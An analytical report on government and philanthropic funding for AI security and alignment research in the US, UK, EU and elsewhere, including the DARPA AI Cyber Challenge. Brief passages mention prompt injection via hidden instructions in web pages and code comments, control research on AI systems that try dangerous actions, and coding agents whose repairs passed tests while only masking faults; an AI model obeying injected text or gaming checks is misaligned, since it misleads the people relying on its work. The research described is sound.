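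NSF's most specific programme on AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, announced in 2023. It funded basic research on how to establish that a system that learns from data will stay within safe limits, including in situations its designers did not expect. NSF announced a first round of $10.9 million in awards that year. The last scheduled deadline for proposals was in January 2024, but the funded projects run for longer.

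The combined total doesn't show how much the partnership added to AI safety funding, because it includes money from two philanthropic funders. If they would otherwise have given that money to other AI safety researchers, only NSF's share was new. But the chance to work with NSF may have persuaded them to give more than they had planned, in which case the extra money was also new.

NSF's general cybersecurity programme, formerly Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, has lasted much longer. NSF has since relaunched it as Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace. Researchers who study attacks on AI models can apply, but so can people working on encryption, privacy or secure hardware, so the programme's total funding is a poor guide to how much it spends on AI security.

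The National AI Research Institutes are much larger awards, of around $20 million each over about five years. One, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara since 2023, develops AI agents to defend computer networks. This is AI for security, the third meaning of "AI security", although anyone building such agents also has to stop attackers from hijacking them. In July 2025, NSF and its partners announced another $100 million for the institutes. Most institutes study other subjects, such as education, farming and materials.

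NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. The House science committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill that would make the resource permanent in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, warned that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies.

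### CAISI, and money that Congress has not yet provided

CAISI mostly does research instead of paying others to do it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name, lists duties that include testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The office also looks for security flaws in foreign systems. American companies take part voluntarily.

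Congress's spending agreement for fiscal 2026 set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have spent less on CAISI and still followed the agreement.

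Many members of Congress think that is too little. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte then called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but was wary of endangering the bill.

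FedScoop reported that an earlier draft bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Neither proposal seems to have gone much further. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists the June vote as the committee bill's latest step. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

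Even if the bill became law, CAISI would not automatically receive $20 million. An authorisation creates or continues a programme and usually sets a limit on what Congress may later give it. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations, normally each year, and these can be much less than the authorised amount. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for NSF in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion.

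CAISI, by contrast, has received money without an authorising law of its own. The executive branch created it and can rename, reorganise or close it fairly easily. An authorising law would mainly protect CAISI from being closed, because a president would find it much harder to close an office that Congress had required by law. Congress could still give it little or no money.

CAISI has problems besides money. The Associated Press reported that a new director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, that a successor resigned after a few months, and that CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Two former officials said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more money. A larger budget would help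 outside researchers less if CAISI didn't publish its results.

### Paying to use AI defences

Some of the money that politicians propose for "AI security" would not fund research. In September 2026, after a series of cyberattacks on water facilities, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a pilot scheme that would give operators of critical infrastructure technical help and free access to advanced AI models so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Non-profit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority.

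The bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031, an average of $20 million a year. This is the same yearly sum as in the CAISI bill, and both bills would only authorise funding, not provide it. A separate scheme in Texas relies on companies volunteering their services and has no significant public budget.

The pilot may be an excellent use of money. A small town's water company could close a dangerous gap within weeks, while a research grant might produce nothing useful for years. Where the operator could not have afforded the tools, the subsidy also seems to fund protection that would not otherwise exist. But the benefit goes mostly to that operator and its customers, and it ends if the subsidy stops and the operator can't pay for the tools itself. The pilot would use existing methods and wouldn't necessarily develop better ones.

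A subsidy for using AI tools could still produce knowledge if the government designed it to. If 400 small water companies qualified and there was money for 200 in the first year, the government could choose the 200 by lottery, have independent testers look for weaknesses at all 400 a year later, and compare the two groups. This would test whether AI tools make small operators safer, at little extra cost. Without a comparison, the pilot would show how many operators took up the offer and how many flaws they fixed, but some of them would have fixed those flaws anyway.

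### Cuts and delays

The government can also start new programmes while its overall research budget shrinks. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that overall federal science funding was due to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science and will come out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it is hard to know how much of it adds to research funding and how much is redirected from other subjects.

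The president asked Congress to cut NSF by 54% in fiscal 2027. In May 2026 a House committee instead approved $7 billion, a 20% cut, according to the American Educational Research Association's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). Even the smaller cut is roughly 200 times the $7.5 million that five AI Forge projects would cost. Most NSF money is unrelated to AI security, and the administration has favoured AI over other fields, so AI security research would bear only a small part of the cut, but that part could still exceed everything AI Forge adds.

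Researchers may also lose money they have already won. From April 2025 NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants because, it said, they no longer fitted its priorities. Many concerned diversity or misinformation, and some of the misinformation projects came from the cybersecurity programme. That summer NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a dispute between the university and the administration, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them. In 2026 members of Congress complained that NSF was holding up nearly $1 billion of grants. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told them he didn't know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded.

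A research group can't easily absorb such shocks, because most of its money pays for people and a doctoral student needs support for about five years. If the government cancelled one grant in ten each year, a student who relied on such grants would have only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finishing the doctorate without losing one. The true rate in 2025 was well below one in ten, but a student choosing between a doctorate and a job at an AI company doesn't know what next year's rate will be. Even a temporary stop can do lasting damage, because a researcher who takes another job in the meantime probably won't come back if a court restores the grant.

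Group leaders can protect themselves by choosing short, safe projects, keeping some money unspent, or picking subjects that seem politically secure. Picking such subjects could help AI security, since the White House has named it a priority. But priorities change, and the administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which projects to fund. Kratsios defended the change as a way to get bolder ideas and said NSF would still judge proposals on merit. Thousands of scientists objected. If the rule takes effect, applicants will have to guess what appointees want as well as what is worth studying.

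The government has less time to cancel a 12-month AI Forge project than a four-year grant, and short projects let it change direction as AI changes. But they are a poor way to keep a team together. A group that relied on AI Forge alone for four years would need to win four times in a row. With a one-in-four chance each time, its odds would be about 1 in 256. Most groups will need longer grants from elsewhere to pay their students between AI Forge projects, and American computer scientists have usually gotten those from NSF.

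## What do Britain, the European Union and other governments fund?

Grants from a foreign government can keep a research team together. Two of the three grant programmes at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accept applicants from any country, and one of those two funds projects for up to two years. Britain also funds AI security research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious, risky science much as DARPA does, and through a laboratory with close ties to British intelligence services.

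### AISI's smaller grants

AISI announced its first grant programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The grants aimed to make society more resilient to AI failures rather than to make any one model safer. Suppose most hospitals in a region used the same model to decide which patients to see first. Each hospital could test the model and find that it rarely made mistakes, but one fault could still disrupt all of them at once. No single hospital would have much reason to pay for research on that risk.

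The programme took applications from British organisations, which could bring in partners from abroad, and the AI Security Institute chose 20 projects. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports grants of up to £200,000 each and about £4 million in all. The total would reach £4 million only if nearly every project received the maximum, so that figure may be a ceiling. The grant-listing site Granted gives £8.5 million for the whole programme, which would leave more than half for later rounds. The site's list of topics includes weaknesses in critical infrastructure, AI-generated misinformation and effects on jobs. Research on jobs is not AI security research even under the British government's broad definition, so some of the £8.5 million should not be counted as AI security funding.

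The £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, deals more directly with AI security. It pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on questions such as how to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards or using AI in cyberattacks. Universities and non-profits anywhere can apply, but companies can't. At those grant sizes, the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

Applicants first send a short expression of interest, and AISI replies within about four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then spend about two weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who knows the subject. A decision follows within another four weeks, so the whole process can take less than three months. AISI originally planned to pay only when a project was complete, but changed to monthly payments so that smaller organisations could afford to take part.

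The Challenge Fund's subject and speed would suit the university team studying attacks on AI agents, but its grants are too small. The study costs $500,000 (about £370,000), nearly twice the fund's largest grant.

### How could an assessor judge additionality?

The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its money. An assessor who took this requirement seriously would have to rank proposals differently. If a project is worth *V* and would go ahead anyway with probability *q*, the expected gain from funding it is

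*V* × (1 − *q*).

Suppose one proposal is worth 10 points and has an 80% chance of going ahead anyway, while another is worth 6 points and has only a 10% chance. The expected gain is 2 points from the first and 5.4 from the second. A panel that looked only at quality would choose the first and get much less for its money. (The formula is a little harsh, because a grant can also speed up a project that would have happened later.)

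Estimating *q* is difficult because applicants have an incentive to understate it. An assessor can look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether the team has applied elsewhere for the same work, what it would do with half the money, whether it has already hired the people and collected the data, and whether a company could sell the result.

Rejected proposals can also help show whether work needed a grant. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to its first two programmes to try its third, the Alignment Project. If a team reapplies several months later and still hasn't started the work, it probably did need a grant, but if the team has nearly finished, it didn't.

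None of this is conclusive, and too much emphasis on *q* would risk funding bad ideas. A team may have no other backers because its field is neglected or because its idea is bad, so a panel has to judge quality first and then use the evidence on additionality to choose among good proposals.

AISI's other preferences may reduce additionality. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects in that programme should normally start about two weeks after the funding agreement is signed. The grants don't cover training, because AISI expects teams to have the necessary skills already. A fully staffed team that can start in two weeks is more likely to deliver, but it is also more likely that it would have done the work without the grant. However, AISI lets applicants include recruitment time in their plans.

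### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, is much larger than the other two programmes. It funds research on control (how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even if it tries to) and alignment (how to build systems that don't try to).

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers at universities, non-profits and companies in any country can apply, and AISI may pair independent researchers with an organisation that can receive the money for them. Projects normally last six to 24 months, although AISI recommended only four to six months for those it funded directly. Winners can also get computing credits and regular advice from AISI's researchers. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) gives a figure of up to £5 million for the computing.

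A university that receives a grant gives up no ownership, but a company may instead receive venture capital from a private investor, who takes a share of the business. Venture capital suits a company with a product to sell, but not research that produces only public knowledge, because the investor needs a return.

The $500,000 team could request its whole budget from this programme and keep its two-year plan. The team is mainly concerned with outsiders who hide instructions in web pages, so it would have to show that its work also bears on misaligned AI. A defence that also limits what a misbehaving agent can do would probably qualify.

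AISI's *How to apply* lists five tests for proposals, and a proposal has to pass all of them.

- The research must be relevant to the programme's aims.
- The plan must be feasible within its time and budget.
- The approach must be new, and more than a small improvement on existing work.
- The results must be usable by developers, regulators or other researchers.
- The team must have the skills to deliver, and its budget must be reasonable.

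This list does not include the Challenge Fund's requirement about research that would not otherwise happen. But applicants must explain why their organisation needs the money, which is a weaker version of that requirement.

The response to the first round was very large, as AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* shows.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
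| Applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | More than 800 | – |
| Shortlisted for a full proposal | 101 | About 13% |
| Funded | 60 | 59% |

Overall, about 7.5% of applicants won funding, though shortlisted teams had better than even odds. The two-stage design also saved applicants a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes three days to write and a full proposal takes 20, full proposals from all 800 applicants would have taken 16,000 days. With a shortlist of 101, the total for both stages falls to about 4,400 days. However, AISI rejected roughly 700 ideas on the basis of a short form and gave those applicants no individual feedback.

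AISI put the total funding at £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, but the true average could be lower. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it described the £27 million as the total "available" for alignment research, although *The Alignment Project*, the programme's website, later described over £27 million as "awarded" to over 60 projects. The total may also include computing time. If that accounted for £5 million, the average project received about £370,000 in cash.

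The winners come from many fields. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, including what it should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

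An AI company seems unlikely to pay two economists to work out a general theory of AI memory. It is less clear whether one would fund the training method, because a company would also profit from more predictable training.

AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026, and *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, AISI had said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to run other academic grants.

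### Company money in a public fund

The Alignment Project has both government and private backers. It began with just over £15 million from a coalition that included AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several others joined later. The British government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, which is 21% of the project's total funding and enough for about 12 average projects.

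Pooling lets researchers write one application instead of five, and lets the funders share the cost of reviewing it. A small foundation with nobody who can judge a proof in learning theory can rely on AISI's reviewers. Funders are also less tempted to leave the research to someone else, because each can see what the others are paying.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's total is roughly $36 million, about three times as much. But as with NSF's partnership with Open Philanthropy, some of that money might have reached similar researchers anyway.

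The more serious worry is that AI companies help pay for research on their own products. A company gains if researchers find a cheap way to make its models safer, but loses if they find a dangerous flaw that it can't fix without delaying a release. It can influence the research without interfering in a project, because applicants who hope for a second grant, free access to models or a job may avoid subjects that would embarrass it. AISI is in an awkward position too, because it tests models from some of the companies that help finance its grants, and relies on those companies for early access.

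AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of selection. The research sponsors who help applicants improve their proposals do not sit on the final assessment panel, and a separate board then decides what to fund. OpenAI said its money would increase the number of projects the programme could support but would not influence which ones were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

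These are sensible rules, but they leave gaps. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms, so the £27 million is less of a single fund than it appears. AISI decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending on who is paying. A funder's promise not to influence selection is less reassuring if that funder can later object to a paper. The simplest improvement would be to disclose who funded each project and guarantee every academic team the right to publish, with a short delay if a finding would help attackers.

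Conflicts of interest can also involve people with no ties to a large AI company. Bengio sits on the programme's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. In a small field, a board with no such connections would probably lack expertise. AISI's rules should have kept Bengio out of any decision about LawZero, and a public record of recusals would let outsiders check that they did.

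A newer British project, the AI Biosecurity Lab, relies on companies even more. The lab, which the government announced in October 2026, will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute in kind, through computing and model credits, access to their most capable models and, in Anthropic's case, technical support.

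Such credits are useful to the laboratory, but their face value overstates what the companies give up. If a company sells a credit for £1 and spends 40p on the computing behind it, a £100 million donation costs it £40 million, or less if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. The laboratory will also build its methods around the donors' models, which could make it expensive to switch later. Most of the laboratory's work uses AI against biological threats rather than studying the security of AI systems, so the £300 million is a poor guide to British spending on AI security research.

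### ARIA

ARIA spends more on related research than AISI's three grant programmes combined, and it works quite differently. A programme director picks a neglected area, designs a programme around it and selects a portfolio of teams to fund.

ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Safeguarded AI lists £59 million for the programme. The programme is based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement, instead of relying on repeated tests that may miss something. The system could be, for example, an AI that controls the valves at a water treatment plant.

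1. Engineers write a "world model", a mathematical description of how the tanks, pumps and valves behave.
2. They write a specification, for example that the chlorine level must stay within a safe range with a probability of at least 99.99%.
3. An AI system designs a controller and produces a proof that the controller meets the specification within the world model.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof.

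The operators have to trust the world model and the specification, but not the AI system that designed the controller, because a false proof would fail the check. If the engineers forgot that a valve can freeze in winter, the proof would be valid and the plant could still fail.

ARIA's first teams are developing the mathematical languages for such models and proofs. They include researchers at Oxford, York, Edinburgh and Tallinn and a few independent researchers. Several of the projects have already ended. Companies had little reason to pay for this theory, so most of the work probably would not have happened without ARIA's money. The risk that nobody will use the results is probably also high.

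The programme has since moved closer to practical cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build software components whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then attack the components. This is a good test because a successful attack could expose a mistake in the specification, which a proof checker would not detect. Much of the work uses AI to secure other software, which is the third meaning of "AI security".

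ARIA's other programme in this area, Scaling Trust, has £49.8 million for tools that let AI agents deal safely with agents they have no reason to trust. For example, a company's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent. The purchasing agent would have to prove that it is authorised to buy, keep its price limit secret and check that the other agent will honour the deal. Testing each agent separately would not show how they interact, which makes this a natural subject for public funding.

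ARIA's Scaling Trust programme has two open tracks. One offers four to six teams £200,000 to £2 million each to build open-source tools. The other offers three research centres and four to 12 smaller teams £100,000 to £3 million each for fundamental research. According to the programme's *Funded projects* page, one early project aims to hide identifying marks in the way a robot moves, so that others can check which policy controls it. Another studies models that learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA also plans a competition called the Arena, where the finished agents and tools will face open-ended tasks and deliberate attacks.

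### The Laboratory for AI Security Research and the 2026 Budget

The British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million. The laboratory studies how hostile states could use AI in attacks and how to protect AI systems from them. It brings together parts of government that can't easily share what they know through an open grant competition. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and Queen's University Belfast.

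The sum is less than a third of the Alignment Project's, but researchers who work alongside GCHQ can choose more realistic problems than a university team that has to guess what a foreign intelligence service can do. They may not be able to publish their most useful findings, though.

Much larger sums followed in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four investments under the heading of AI security.

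| Investment | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including the AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million | Detect biological threats and develop medical countermeasures |
| AISI | £120 million | Test AI systems, study their risks and develop technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and other computer systems |
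| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to improve Britain's cyber defences |

Of the £415 million total, only AISI's £120 million (29%) is mainly for studying AI systems themselves. The Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British companies that work on AI and cybersecurity, which is five times the size of AISI's Challenge Fund.

The Treasury did not say how much of AISI's money would go to outside researchers. A tenth of it, £12 million, would fund about 27 projects of the Alignment Project's average size. AISI could also award no grants and spend the whole sum on its own staff and computers. That might well be a good use of the money, since AISI's researchers can test unreleased models that most universities never see.

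### The European Union

The European Union often pays only part of a project's cost. Its SecureAI call, under the Digital Europe Programme, covers up to 70% of eligible costs. The programme exists mainly to get digital technology into use, so it suits a company or public body that will benefit from the result and can pay the rest.

Co-funding screens out some poor proposals, because an organisation that has to find 30% of the money itself is unlikely to propose something it considers worthless. But it also favours projects with a private return, which are the ones most likely to happen without a subsidy. For the $1 million shared defence, which needed a subsidy of just over 20%, a 70% subsidy would pay the company about $500,000 more than necessary. A university that expects no return might turn down the same offer because it cannot cover the remaining 30%.

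The headline rate can mislead, because the EU also limits which costs are eligible. It normally pays for overhead, such as buildings and administration, as a flat percentage of a project's direct costs. This is 25% in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and 7% in Digital Europe. The table shows the effect on a project with €1 million of direct costs and €500,000 of actual overhead.

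| Type of funding | Costs the EU accepts | EU payment | Share of the full €1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe research project, at 100% | €1.25 million | €1.25 million | 83% |
| Horizon Europe innovation project in a company, at 70% | €1.25 million | €875,000 | 58% |
| Digital Europe project, at 70% | €1.07 million | €749,000 | 50% |

A "70%" grant can therefore cover only half of the real cost, and even a "100%" grant can leave a gap. AISI promises to pay all eligible costs, but its grants can also leave a gap because it accepts only overhead that directly supports the project.

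Horizon Europe suits basic research better. It usually requires a consortium of organisations from several countries, which spreads knowledge but takes months to arrange. A 2025 call offered €40 million for using generative AI in cybersecurity. Its main purpose was to defend other systems with AI, as with several of the British investments. Horizon Europe has also supported the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies that studies the robustness, privacy and human oversight of AI systems.

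The EU also buys research directly. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models, invited bids for research contracts worth about €9.08 million. The contracts were for technical work on AI safety, including chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission needs particular tests to do its job as a regulator, so it has good reason to specify the work and pay the full price. Companies subject to the rules would be poor candidates to design those tests, even if they were willing to help pay for them.

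### Other governments

Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024. Researchers propose some of the institute's projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The government specifies the rest, which the National Research Council leads. This lets academics pursue questions that officials haven't thought of, while officials can still get answers they need.

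Australia committed A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute, which it planned to open in early 2026. The institute's main job is to assess AI systems and advise the government, so the sum is not a grant budget. Joining the Alignment Project lets Australia support outside research without building its own selection process.

Singapore invested S$50 million in a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later. The original money covered AI as well as privacy and other technologies for trustworthy data use. Using a suitable existing research centre can help a government start quickly, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the spending is new.

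Japan funds AI security research through its Key and Advanced Technology R&D programme, which supports technologies important to economic security. AI security projects get only a small part of the programme's roughly ¥500 billion, which also funds fields such as space, the oceans and biotechnology.

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. The government also offers companies tax relief for AI research.

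China's National Natural Science Foundation has a long-running programme on explainable AI methods that can be applied to many tasks. Its calls have offered about 800,000 yuan for a three-year exploratory project and about 3 million yuan for a larger four-year one. The smaller grants are below £100,000, although salaries in Chinese universities are lower and the figures exclude overhead. Only part of the programme concerns interpretability, and the work on methods that apply to many tasks may simply make AI more capable.

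The table below lists the main programmes. The sums should be compared with care, because some pay for outside research, some pay for a government's own staff, and some cover much more than AI security.

| Programme | Sum | Years | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5 million, about £4 million of it in the first phase | Announced in 2024 | 20 projects led by British organisations |
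| AISI Challenge Fund | £5 million | Opened in 2025 | Universities and non-profits worldwide |
| Alignment Project | £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists | First awards in 2026 | 60 projects in eight countries |
| ARIA Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Still open in late 2026 | Universities, companies and independent researchers |
| ARIA Scaling Trust | £49.8 million | Still open in late 2026 | Universities, companies and non-profits |
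| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million at first | Announced in 2024 | British agencies and universities |
| Extra funding for AISI | £120 million | Announced in October 2026 | AISI |
| EU SecureAI call | Up to 70% of eligible costs | Part of Digital Europe, 2021–2027 | Organisations able to pay the rest |
| Horizon Europe call on generative AI for cybersecurity | €40 million | 2025 | Research consortia |
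| EU AI Office contracts | About €9.08 million | Bids invited in 2025 | Contractors |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The institute, CIFAR researchers and the National Research Council |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Planned to open in 2026 | Mainly the institute |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Nanyang Technological University and partners |
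| Japan's Key and Advanced Technology programme | About ¥500 billion for all fields | Several years | Companies, universities and laboratories |
| China's programme on explainable and general AI | About 800,000 to 3 million yuan per project | Three or four years per project | Mainly universities and research institutes |

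## When do prizes and purchase commitments work better than grants?

Nearly all the programmes above pay researchers before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. A prize or a purchase commitment pays only once it has succeeded, so the government needs a measurable goal but doesn't have to predict who will reach it. A prize can therefore go to an unknown group that a grant panel would usually pass over for a team with a good record.

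### Who can afford to enter?

Entrants can gain more than the prize money, such as publicity or a product they can sell. If those other benefits are worth *A*, a team with costs *C* and a chance *p* of winning a prize *P* comes out ahead on average when

*p* × *P* + *A* > *C*.

A team with a 5% chance of winning a $1 million prize would win $50,000 on average, so it will enter only if that amount plus any other benefits exceeds its costs. The university team whose study of attacks on AI agents costs $500,000 would need more than $450,000 in other benefits. A company that could sell the resulting defence might expect that much, but few university groups would.

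Prizes can have low additionality because they most easily attract teams that were already close to doing the work. A team whose other benefits exceed its costs would have gone ahead without the prize.

Suppose 20 equally good teams each spend $50,000 competing for a $1 million prize. Together they spend as much as the prize is worth, and many of them probably try the same ideas. The funder could instead give two grants of $500,000. Grants are better if the funder can recognise the best teams in advance, and the prize is better if the winner is likely to be someone the funder would have rejected.

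Entrants in some contests together spend far more than the prize is worth. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, note that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight. The teams spent an average of nearly $4 million each, but if their chances were equal, each could expect to win only about $385,000 on average. Either the teams expected large benefits besides the prize or many of them overestimated their chances.

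### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It did not reward teams for securing the AI systems themselves. For example, an attacker might tell the AI to ignore a flaw by hiding an instruction in a program's comments. Stopping that attack would be AI security research as defined here, but the contest gave no points for it.

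The prizes came to $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* page, and DARPA paid most of that before the final. It gave seven small businesses $1 million each to develop their systems (DARPA, 2024). These awards replaced an earlier plan to fund small firms through an existing research programme (DARPA, 2023). DARPA chose seven finalists from the 42 teams in the semifinal and awarded them $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). The top three in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

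The contest was partly push funding, because small businesses received $7 million before they had working systems and a semifinal prize could pay for the next year's work. The semifinal and final prizes totaled $22.5 million, an average of about $536,000 for each of the 42 teams, which is slightly more than the university team's study cost. These sums help explain why serious groups entered.

The final ran for about 143 hours in 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how a system earned points.

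1. The organisers took widely used open-source programs and planted flaws in them, mostly modelled on flaws from the past.
2. Each system searched a whole program, or a recent change to one, for an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A working example earned one to two points.
3. The system then wrote a repair that had to remove the flaw without breaking the program, for three to six points.
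4. It could also earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from another security tool was correct, and up to seven for linking its findings about a flaw. A wrong link cost points.

Most scores fell by up to half as time passed, and inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score further. Theori, a security company, had more points than its rival Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy. It finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, and won $1.5 million less than it would have without the penalty.

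The results improved greatly between the two rounds. The figures below come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and programme manager Carney's presentation in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The number of planted flaws in the final includes DARPA's later correction.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
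| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to repair | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Part of the improvement probably came from the commercial AI models the teams used, which got much better over that year. Nobody ran the 2024 systems with 2025 models to measure how much the newer models contributed.

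Later counts of real flaws are higher than DARPA's. Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that engineers reproduced 27 issues. However, the affected projects did not regard all of these as security problems, and another tool had already found one.

DARPA's most quoted figure, a cost of about $152 per task, is easy to misread. Carney's slides define it as the cost of one success of any kind, such as finding a flaw or linking two findings. Total spending on computing and AI models in the final was $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones that teams repaired. That overstates what a single user would pay, since seven systems searched the same code. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems.

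Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at Georgia Tech, a member of the winning team, tested how well standard tools handled the same 63 flaws. An ordinary program that tests software with varied inputs found 34 of them. A general coding agent, given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly repaired 33. The finalists also found 22 flaws that the ordinary program missed, mostly because language models could interpret the code. But several systems broke down partway through the final, including those of the second- and third-placed teams. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

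The contest therefore rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as new research. That may be fine, because a hospital has little use for an innovative system that crashes after a few days. But a sponsor who wants a scientific advance should include a standard system among the entrants and pay only those that beat it.

Measurement was imperfect even here. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one standard coding agent's repairs that had passed every automatic test, and 46% of another's. One common mistake was to limit how many times a faulty loop could run instead of correcting the fault that made it run forever. Software repair is among the easiest security problems to measure, so a prize for a vaguer goal would need a lot of human judgement.

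The contest attracted varied entrants. Three finalist teams came mainly from industry, three came mainly from universities, and the winning team combined both. The fourth-placed team, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, had AI write over 90% of its code. A grant panel in 2023 might well have rejected that approach.

### From prize to use

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on the contest's cloud computers, which no longer existed. They built a framework that runs the systems on ordinary machines and moved the winning system onto it, where it found ten new flaws in eight projects. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation took over the framework in April 2026.

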